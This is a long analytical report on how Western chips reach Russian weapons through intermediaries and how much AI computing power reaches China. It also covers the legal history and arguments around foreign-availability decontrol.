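Kharon did not show that any chip recovered in Ukraine had taken either route, and it found no evidence that STMicroelectronics had broken export controls or sanctions. Avnet said it screens customers and transactions, but declined to discuss Hobbywing. Most of the growth in Hobbywing's chip purchases came after the documented exports to Russia, which weakens the link between the two. Speed controllers of this kind run electric motors, but the Geran-4 has a jet engine, and the STM32 in a Geran is typically in the flight controller. The longer route therefore fits smaller battery-powered drones better than the weapon Tang opens with.

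The first links in the chain are still well documented, because companies preparing to sell shares disclosed them. An authorised distributor's checks may reveal nothing, because Hobbywing is a real manufacturer that uses the chips in its own products, and the Russian buyer appears several sales later.

Sanctions on the company closest to Russia in the supply chain have had limited effect so far. Sanrui's 2025 filings listed two newly important customers that had begun exporting to drone makers in "Eastern Europe". Trade records showed companies in one of these customers' networks shipping motors and electronics to Russian firms. After Washington listed Xintuo, the contact details on a T-Motor website registered to Xintuo were changed to those of a sister company.

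### Why a drone maker keeps the same chip

A microcontroller is harder to replace than a resistor because the drone's software is written for that particular chip. The code depends on which pins read the sensors, which timers drive the motors and how the chip's other circuits respond. Switching to a different chip may require new code, a new board layout and new flight tests. Tang reports that drone specialists value the STM32 more for its compatibility with other parts than for its performance.

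Engineers can often reuse the parts of the old program that only do calculations, because many rival chips also use Arm processor cores. Chinese manufacturers such as GigaDevice also sell chips designed as close substitutes for some STM32 models.

Redesign is a one-off cost, so its importance depends on how many drones a plant builds. For example, a redesign might cost $2 million, and intermediaries might add $5 to the price of each of a drone's ten microcontrollers. A plant that builds 2,000 drones a month would then pay

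2,000 × 10 × $5 = $100,000

extra each month, and the redesign would pay for itself after 20 months. These figures are invented, but they show why a higher price alone may not make a plant switch. Fear that the supply will stop could do so much sooner.

NXP chips have disappeared from Russian drones, which shows that Russia can change brands when it has to. It has had less success replacing chips in missiles. Vlasiuk said that Russia tried to replace American microchips with its own in 2025 but returned to American ones in 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia keeps using American components in ballistic, cruise missiles*. Glavcom describes the same reversal in the Kinzhal's onboard computer. If this is right, the fall in Western parts that Vlasiuk reported in new Iskanders in September 2025 may have been temporary. Russian engineers may find Russian chips much harder to use than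 Chinese ones, which would also explain why Russia has replaced more chips in drones.

Building a chip into another product can also change its legal origin. Customs law in many countries treats a product as coming from the place of its last "substantial transformation", broadly the step that turned the inputs into a new and different article. When a Shenzhen factory solders a Malaysian-packaged STM32 onto a speed controller, the finished unit can become a Chinese product with its own customs code, and its export papers need not mention STMicroelectronics. The export ban on the loose chip is unchanged, but a customs officer looking for that chip would have to open a box labelled as a Chinese drone part.

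### What customs records and leaked files prove

A good customs record lists the seller, the Russian buyer, the date, the value and often the brand. It can show that a named company sold STMicroelectronics goods to Russia, but the place of manufacture is only what someone declared. The record doesn't show where the goods went after the importer, and how the seller got them may also be unknown. Swissinfo's *Switzerland leads Europe in technology found in Russia's weapons* reports that antenna connectors from the Swiss company Huber+Suhner reached a Hong Kong supplier of the Russian military in January 2024. The documents do not show how the connectors got there, and Huber+Suhner said it lacked the information to reconstruct the sale.

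Even finding every record of one chip is difficult. OSINTFlow's *STM32 supply chain reconstruction* searched commercial trade databases for deliveries related to one model, the STM32F407VET6, between January 2022 and May 2026. Traders declared similar chips under the codes for processors or for other integrated circuits, and used abbreviated or generic descriptions. For three trading companies, the study estimated more than 300,000 STM32-related parts declared at over $2.5 million, or about $8 each. Recorded trade peaked in 2023 and then declined, but did not stop.

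The estimate may include chips that are not STM32s, but it shows how little money the trade requires. If a Geran used ten such chips, 300,000 would supply 30,000 drones, nearly as many as Russia launched in 2025. In national trade totals, $2.5 million over more than four years would be too small to notice.

*The West Builds the Chips, China Supplies Them, Russia Fires the Missiles* (Moiseienko, 2026) uses leaked invoices, price lists and letters obtained by Dallas, a private intelligence company. One Russian distributor told a sanctioned communications plant that it was a trusted supplier to several arms groups. The same plant ordered chips from Altera, an American brand, with papers stating that they were for the state defence order. STMicroelectronics is also among the brands in the files.

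Such papers can show what a buyer wanted and what a seller knew about the destination. But a price list does not prove a delivery, and an order does not identify the chip inside a particular missile. Tracing that chip would require matching the markings on the recovered part to the manufacturer's sales records and then to every later sale. Ukraine's prosecutors have sent 28 requests for legal assistance to other countries to trace supply channels, according to the Kyiv Independent.

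### Which law applies to a chip made abroad

Governments disagree about who should act on this evidence. RBC-Ukraine reported in April 2026 that Vlasiuk had described an "endless ping-pong" between the Swiss and Italian governments, with each saying that STMicroelectronics' production is in China and not on its own territory. Switzerland's economic affairs agency, SECO, says it prosecutes violations consistently and has tripled its staff since 2022. Vlasiuk replies that Switzerland cannot keep relying on having no Swiss factories and no direct exports to Russia, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss components also found in new Russian weapons*.

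The claim that STM32 chips are made in China is at best partly right. Some are packaged or wholly made there, but others come through Malaysia, and some of the silicon comes from France. The claim also leaves out the Netherlands, where the parent company, STMicroelectronics, has its legal seat. The EU's Russia regulation, No 833/2014, applies to companies formed under a member state's law wherever they operate, so the Dutch authorities have a legal link to STMicroelectronics even if no chip enters the Netherlands.

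A European company's Malaysian subsidiary is a separate company under Malaysian law, so EU sanctions do not bind it directly. Since June 2024, EU rules have required the European parent to make its "best efforts" to ensure that companies it controls abroad do not undermine the sanctions. To enforce this, a regulator would have to show that the parent did too little, which is harder than proving an illegal export.

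EU law works through contracts for a contract factory such as Huahong, which is neither European nor controlled by STMicroelectronics. Companies that share protected designs or trade secrets for CHP items must forbid their foreign partners from using them for goods bound for Russia. If Huahong or one of its customers broke such a term, STMicroelectronics could sue or stop cooperating, but the EU would have no direct power over the Chinese plant.

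Independent distributors are even further from the manufacturer. EU exporters must include a ban on re-export to Russia in many contracts for these goods, but that clause binds only the first buyer. Vlasiuk counts three or four intermediaries between the manufacturer and Russia. Infineon, a German chipmaker whose products also appear in the Hong Kong study, told ICIJ that tracking every later resale of its products is extremely difficult.

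American law is broader because it follows the goods. If the foreign direct product rule covers an STM32, it applies whether a Malaysian subsidiary, a Chinese factory or a Hong Kong reseller has the chip. In 2024, Bilousova and colleagues urged the rest of the coalition to give its controls the same reach. But proving knowledge of the destination remains an obstacle. A leaked price list addressed to a Russian buyer may prove that a reseller knew, but it does not show what the manufacturer or its first distributor knew.

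Building the chip into another product can also take it outside the American rules. Those rules generally apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or if the direct product rule covers the finished product. A European-designed chip packaged in Malaysia would not normally be considered an American part, so it would not count toward the 25% in a Chinese speed controller.

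ICIJ reports that Hong Kong's government enforces only United Nations sanctions, and the UN has imposed none on Russia, which can veto them in the Security Council. A Hong Kong trader who sends an STM32 to Moscow can therefore break American law without breaking Hong Kong's sanctions law.

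## Estimates of the AI computing power that reaches China

AI chips pass through far fewer hands than microcontrollers, but many still reach buyers whom the United States wants to exclude. The American company Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other firms build them into servers, some of which go to data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates on its page *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share includes chips that it makes itself.

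China gets AI computing power from licensed imports, smuggling, foreign plants that unknowingly make chips for Chinese customers, its own production, and computers that its companies rent abroad. Researchers measure all of it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the usual method is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This method leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

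### Licensed imports

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Washington eased the rule in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

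Both governments have since made exceptions. The United States considers licences for the stronger H200 case by case, and in 2026 China allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Because Beijing is also holding down licensed sales, low sales are a poor measure of how tight the American controls are.

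### Smuggling, counted from both ends

Epoch AI built two models of chip smuggling, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one of chips reaching buyers in China. Every smuggled chip does both, so the two models should give roughly the same total.

The diversion model starts with allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power.

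US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending the servers on to China. The prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that the company had nowhere to put so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some of them may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. C4ADS (2026) traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of people who may have ties to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

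According to Raj's *Explained*, American investigators opened the Megaspeed case in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that the listing lacks a designation that extends its restrictions to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the separate worldwide rule for advanced computing chips still applies, so the gap matters less than it seems.

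Epoch AI first reduced the total from these cases, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It allowed for between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and for between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then took off about 20% for errors in the reporting. With the middle value of each range, and 30,000 H100-equivalents for the smaller cases, the calculation is roughly

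(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The next step accounts for undetected smuggling by dividing the detected amount by the share that investigators detect. Epoch AI's middle value for this share is about 25%, influenced by estimates that the authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text, but a note gives the top as 60%.

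| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simplified calculation comes close to the full model, which draws each uncertain value at random many times. The model's median is about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate than those for some other illicit trades because catching a regular smuggler also exposes his earlier shipments.

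Detecting a past shipment is much easier than stopping one. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers in October 2026, worth about $12.2 million, that the shipper had declared as electric components. Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June of 72 servers. There is little more in public records. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

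The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. For that year Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The middle values, on a scale of ratios, are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips:

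75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such dealers, which raises the total to about 143,000. Its estimates for 2025 have a wider range, partly because the Financial Times reported that a single dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months. For the two years together, the resale model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

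The method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers can also advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI combined its two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the higher of the two models' medians than the weights would suggest, because both models allow for a small chance of very large totals, and one large draw can pull an average up.

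Averaging the two models also narrows the range, but only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. The models share several cases, and some of the Supermicro servers may be the same ones the Financial Times found on sale. The lower limit of 290,000 is therefore less certain than it appears.

To turn the estimate into a share of China's total, the other sources have to be added. Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations as a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself, which puts that amount at about 1.2 million. The smuggled share is then

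0.66 ÷ (1.2 + 0.66) = 35%

Smuggling's share would be 19% at one end of the range and 57% at the other, so it could be a useful supplement for China or its largest source of AI chips.

Smuggling also grew as legal routes closed. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, the year Washington restricted the H20 for three months and dealers turned to Nvidia's newer and much faster B200.

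### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

Earlier estimates of the total were somewhat lower. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Both estimates build on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

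*No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of power demand for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be about 1.1 million H100s. The number of H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were newer models, which do more computation per watt. The estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate ends.

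Customs records provide a check that does not depend on dealers or indictments. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, as Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found. Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia have the same kind of gap, with the buyer's records far above the seller's. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it would be worth

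3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents

or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Part of the gap may be innocent, because a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can count as Malaysian in China's records and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of the servers may also have contained chips that needed no licence. Nor can the gap simply be added to the 660,000, because it may include servers from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

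### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

The Chinese company Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power with its Ascend chips, many of which contain foreign silicon. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, the company got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which the study describes as a shell company. The finished chips would count as Chinese production in statistics, although the hardest manufacturing step took place in Taiwan.

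The amount of computing power from this source is very uncertain. Until November 2026, foreign chip plants and packaging firms could self-certify some advanced chips for Chinese designers, without an American licence. Washington then closed that route, and TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the change but does not estimate how much computing power it affects.

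Memory now limits Huawei more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on this memory took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year depends on four supplies of memory:

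| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

These 1.5 million chips are equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 are equal to about 23 million, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is

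0.88 ÷ 23 = 3.8%

If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an extreme case, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made assumptions generous to Huawei and reached similar shares, putting Huawei's output of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output grows in both sets of estimates, but Nvidia's grows faster. China can still benefit without matching Nvidia, which supplies most of the world. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would equal almost half of what China had at the end of 2025 from legal imports, domestic production and smuggling combined.

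Chinese plants also depend on foreign machines. SMIC, which makes Huawei's newer processors, has to print its finest circuits without ASML's most advanced equipment. CNAS estimated that only 26% of SMIC's 7 nm chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's, according to Heffernan's article on the divided market. At those rates, SMIC would need about three and a half times as much wafer area as TSMC for each working chip of the same size.

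Many of the machines arrive through third countries. In 2025 China imported more chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore than from the United States, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American equipment makers have moved some of their production there. The three largest openly reported nearly $19 billion in sales to China in fiscal 2025, well above what customs data by shipping origin imply, Nikkei Asia found. China's effort to replace American chips therefore still relies on American machines, and data on shipping origin alone hide much of that reliance.

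By 2030, how fast Chinese plants expand may matter more than how well the United States polices smuggling and rental. In one scenario from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Washington strictly controls both and withdraws H200 licences. In 2030, installed US computing power would then be 17 times what Chinese firms can access if Chinese production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows quickly.

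### Computers rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without bringing them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Export controls on chips did not generally forbid this, because the chips had gone lawfully to a Malaysian data centre and stayed there.

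ChinaTalk estimates that computers rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but the November figure comes from a new estimation model, so the share may not have fallen. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models, the rented share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The share is higher there because rented chips are grouped in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

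Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of their computing power is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk infers who the tenants are. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that it says has a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance.

Demand was still growing when the US government intervened. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented total. American officials returned the applications without a decision. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a significant scale. The estimates above describe the trade before this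 rule could have much effect.

### Adding up the sources

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's AI computing power in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed by the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). The separate estimates give a similar total. If Huawei's 880,000 are 80% of domestic output, all Chinese makers produce about 1.1 million.

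| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, to the end of 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.7 million |
| Chinese-made chips, 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Computers rented abroad, 2026 | 1.0 million |
| Total | 4.0 million |

The table omits smuggling and licensed imports in 2026. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the total would be nearly 4.5 million. ChinaTalk's figures imply a larger total of 6 million, of which 1.2 million is a fifth. The estimates of American-designed chips matter more for judging the controls. The Institute for Progress expects these chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027.

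Some market forecasts, by contrast, have Chinese suppliers taking nearly 80% of China's AI server market. This can be true while Huawei produces less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, because the two percentages have different denominators. Nvidia sells to the whole world, whereas a forecast of China's server market covers equipment sold openly inside China. Beijing and Washington have both kept Nvidia's part of that market small. If licensed imports came to 275,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, the Chinese share would be

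1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 0.275) = 80%

But Chinese companies also use chips that such a forecast would probably miss. ChinaTalk estimates that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If smuggling also continued at its 2025 level of 480,000, the Chinese-made share of new computing power would fall to

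1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 0.275 + 0.7 + 0.48) = 43%

The 2026 figures for licensed imports and smuggling are assumptions. A forecast may count servers or sales revenue instead of computing power, which would give Chinese suppliers a larger share.

### Why good Chinese models are weak evidence about chips

The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A company can make a strong model with few chips, borrowed knowledge or somebody else's chips, so the small lag does not prove that the controls have failed.

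A country short of chips can concentrate them on a few projects. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a limited total supply of chips restricts how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. Rankings of the best single model would miss these effects. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could reflect a shortage of chips to serve customers but also the firms' habit of giving models away, so revenue is not a reliable measure either.

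Chinese developers also use distillation, training new models on the answers of stronger American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would normally give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. If so, the lag of six and a half months partly reflects how easily Chinese firms can obtain American models' answers, which chip controls don't prevent.

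Some Chinese models also owe their quality to American hardware. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The United States does not license Blackwells for China, so the labs would have had to rent or smuggle them. Such models are evidence of gaps in the controls, but they don't show that Chinese chips are good enough to build leading models.

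Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is the most prominent case. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained models partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Failed attempts to use Chinese chips are more direct evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips and software have improved since, and Chinese developers increasingly use them, but according to Epoch AI, these developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

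### Could China also supply Russia?

Sberbank, the state-controlled Russian bank that develops the GigaChat models, wants to buy Chinese AI chips as a substitute for those restricted by sanctions, but China cannot make enough of them for its own needs.

A modest order is probably within reach. A cluster of 10,000 Ascends would take less than 1% of Huawei's output for 2026. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, so the chips would cost about $200 million, or more if Russia had to pay the kind of premium it pays for other Chinese goods. At the average power of Huawei's 2026 chips, the cluster would be equal to

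10,000 × (0.88 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 5,900 H100s

This would help a bank train and run its own models, but it is far below the level of the leading American developers. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, a fifth of Huawei's 2026 chip production. China would have to take those from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have been trying to buy more than a million American chips because they cannot get enough at home.

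Huawei has less to lose from an American penalty than most exporters because it has been on the Entity List since 2019. Its bank and shipping company may be more cautious. Sberbank could also avoid the shipment by renting computers in China, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia, though this would still use scarce Chinese capacity.

China makes far more ordinary chips than Russia needs, but limits on the memory and machines it can buy also restrict how many AI chips it can sell to Russia.

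## Should the controls be dropped? The arguments and the replies

Russian missile plants still get Western-brand chips, and Chinese companies still train AI models on American hardware. One possible response is to repeal the controls. Since the 1970s, American law has treated that choice as a question of foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get enough of a comparable item from suppliers outside the controls. Officials have seldom lifted a control because of foreign availability.

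### The legal test

Under the *Statement of policy* in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, today's main statute, controls that one country applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and Washington should limit them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Officials can depart from this guidance. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was firmer. Under that law, the President "shall not impose" controls on goods that he finds freely available abroad in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, though he could still keep them if national security required it.

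The working procedure is Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which still cites the 1979 act as its authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four criteria, and an item has to meet all of them:

- Available in fact: the target country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- Non-US source: the supplier is outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
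- Sufficient quantity: for countries such as Russia and China, there is enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would add little to their military potential.
- Comparable quality: the item meets the specifications on the American control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance and service life.

If the commerce secretary finds that an item passes the test, the government lifts the licence requirement or approves the licence in dispute. It can still refuse for foreign policy reasons. The President can also override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

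Smuggled goods probably do not count. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, took the second criterion to mean a product outside American export controls (*Export Controls*, cited below, 1988). On that reading, an Nvidia chip on sale in Shenzhen does not meet the criterion, however easy it is to buy. Substitutes can therefore justify decontrol under the law, but re-exported chips are a problem for enforcement.

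Part 768 also applies only to national security controls. Many of the ordinary chips that Russia may not buy need no licence for most other countries, so a manufacturer probably could not use the procedure to have the controls on them lifted. The four criteria are still useful for judging the controls, even where the criteria have no legal force.

### How often the test has led to decontrol

By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments of foreign availability and completed nine, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Two led to decontrol. In three others, officials decided that the existing rules already required no licence, and in four they found no foreign availability. The completed assessments took 16 months on average, against a target of 90 days.

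One of the two decontrolled products was the automatic wafer saw, which cuts silicon wafers into chips. Mendelowitz (1987), in *The Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, testified for the audit agency that the case had already lasted more than 29 months. The Defense Department took about seven months to answer Commerce's draft, and Commerce then took almost six more to publish its finding. The dispute over wire bonders, which connect a chip to its package, lasted longer. The President declined Defense's request to override the finding, but further disagreements between the departments delayed its publication.

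Few companies asked for an assessment. Mendelowitz suggested that they expected the process to lead to little decontrol and worried about the cost of providing proof and the exposure of trade secrets. Most also cared more about markets outside the Soviet bloc, which accounted for only 3,867 of the 114,585 licence applications in fiscal 1986.

In a more recent case, the industry association SEMI claimed in July 2014 that China could already get comparable plasma etching equipment, which carves circuits into silicon, from a Chinese maker. American officials visited the maker and a chip plant using one of its machines. In February 2015 they announced in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, that the equipment met all four criteria. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*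 (2015) only made the equipment eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. A finding of foreign availability does not bind later governments for long, since in 2022 Washington cut China off from tools for making advanced chips.

The procedure is now hardly used. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), officials expected two submissions, each taking 255 hours to prepare. Because there are so few submissions, the small number of findings is poor evidence that foreign substitutes are scarce.

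### Personal computers and CoCom, 1989

The United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful technology to communist countries from 1949 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had 17 members in 1989 (all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia) and decided by consensus.

On 18 July 1989 the US commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, announced a finding of foreign availability for a common class of personal computer. According to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom sold such machines, and factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were already assembling some. The next day the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told reporters that the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps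 Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989) reported that former and current Pentagon officials argued the Soviets could link the computers into large networks for research, logistics and communications.

Mosbacher and Cheney disagreed about how many of these computers Soviet buyers could get. Mosbacher could show that the buyers had access to them, but Cheney's objection would still hold if they could get only a few, and a count of vendors does not show how many they could get. The allies had no reason to resist the change, however, because the United States had been the only CoCom member opposed to the sales.

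They asked for more. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) reported that the final order, which took effect on 15 August, added laptops and a more powerful IBM desktop. The order kept the ban on rugged military versions and strict controls on certain graphics workstations. Exporters had to ship complete computers, so that Soviet buyers could not order the components separately for other uses. Top models with Intel's 80386 processor also stayed under strict control, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*. Washington gave up controlling a product that dozens of firms made but kept its controls on the newest chips.

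As newly industrialising countries learned to make the goods on CoCom's lists, its members had to either decontrol those goods or bring the new makers into the system, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Members asked these countries to control their own exports and the re-export of CoCom goods. In return, Austria, Finland, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland received easier access to American licences, although CoCom as a whole offered no reward and imposed no real penalty for refusing. This approach suits a new maker that wants good relations with the sanctioning states, but the main new maker of ordinary chips today is China, which is itself a target of controls and has little reason to join.

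### "The goods arrive anyway"

Three Berkeley researchers called hardware controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). They cited the Chinese company Tencent, which had used restricted Nvidia chips and had also trained a strong model, Hunyuan-Large, on the weaker H20. American companies could lawfully sell the H20 to China at the time, so the Tencent model shows that Washington had set its limit too high to stop such work. It is less evidence about whether a lower limit would have worked. The working paper *The Gift of Sanctions* goes further and argues that the sanctions on Russia helped the country.

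Arrival alone does not make a control useless, since the buyer may pay more for the goods. Russian customs records for early 2023 put chip imports at about $200 million a month, for roughly the pre-war quantity at about twice the pre-war price. If half of that spending was the extra cost, repeal would save Russian buyers about

$200 million × 12 × 0.5 = $1.2 billion a year

The saving would be around 1% of Russia's defence spending, if the economy is worth somewhat over $2 trillion and defence takes 7.5% of it. The estimate also assumes that prices would fall back to their old level and that importers declared them honestly. The saving would not decide the war, but that is no reason to grant it.

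Repeal would also help Russia in ways that prices don't reflect. A Russian plant could order from the manufacturer, get engineering support and stop worrying about counterfeits. Ukraine would lose its grounds for asking chipmakers to trace serial numbers. Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, treats the leaks as an enforcement failure and presses chipmakers and their home governments to do more. He credits such pressure with nearly eliminating NXP parts from Russian drones.

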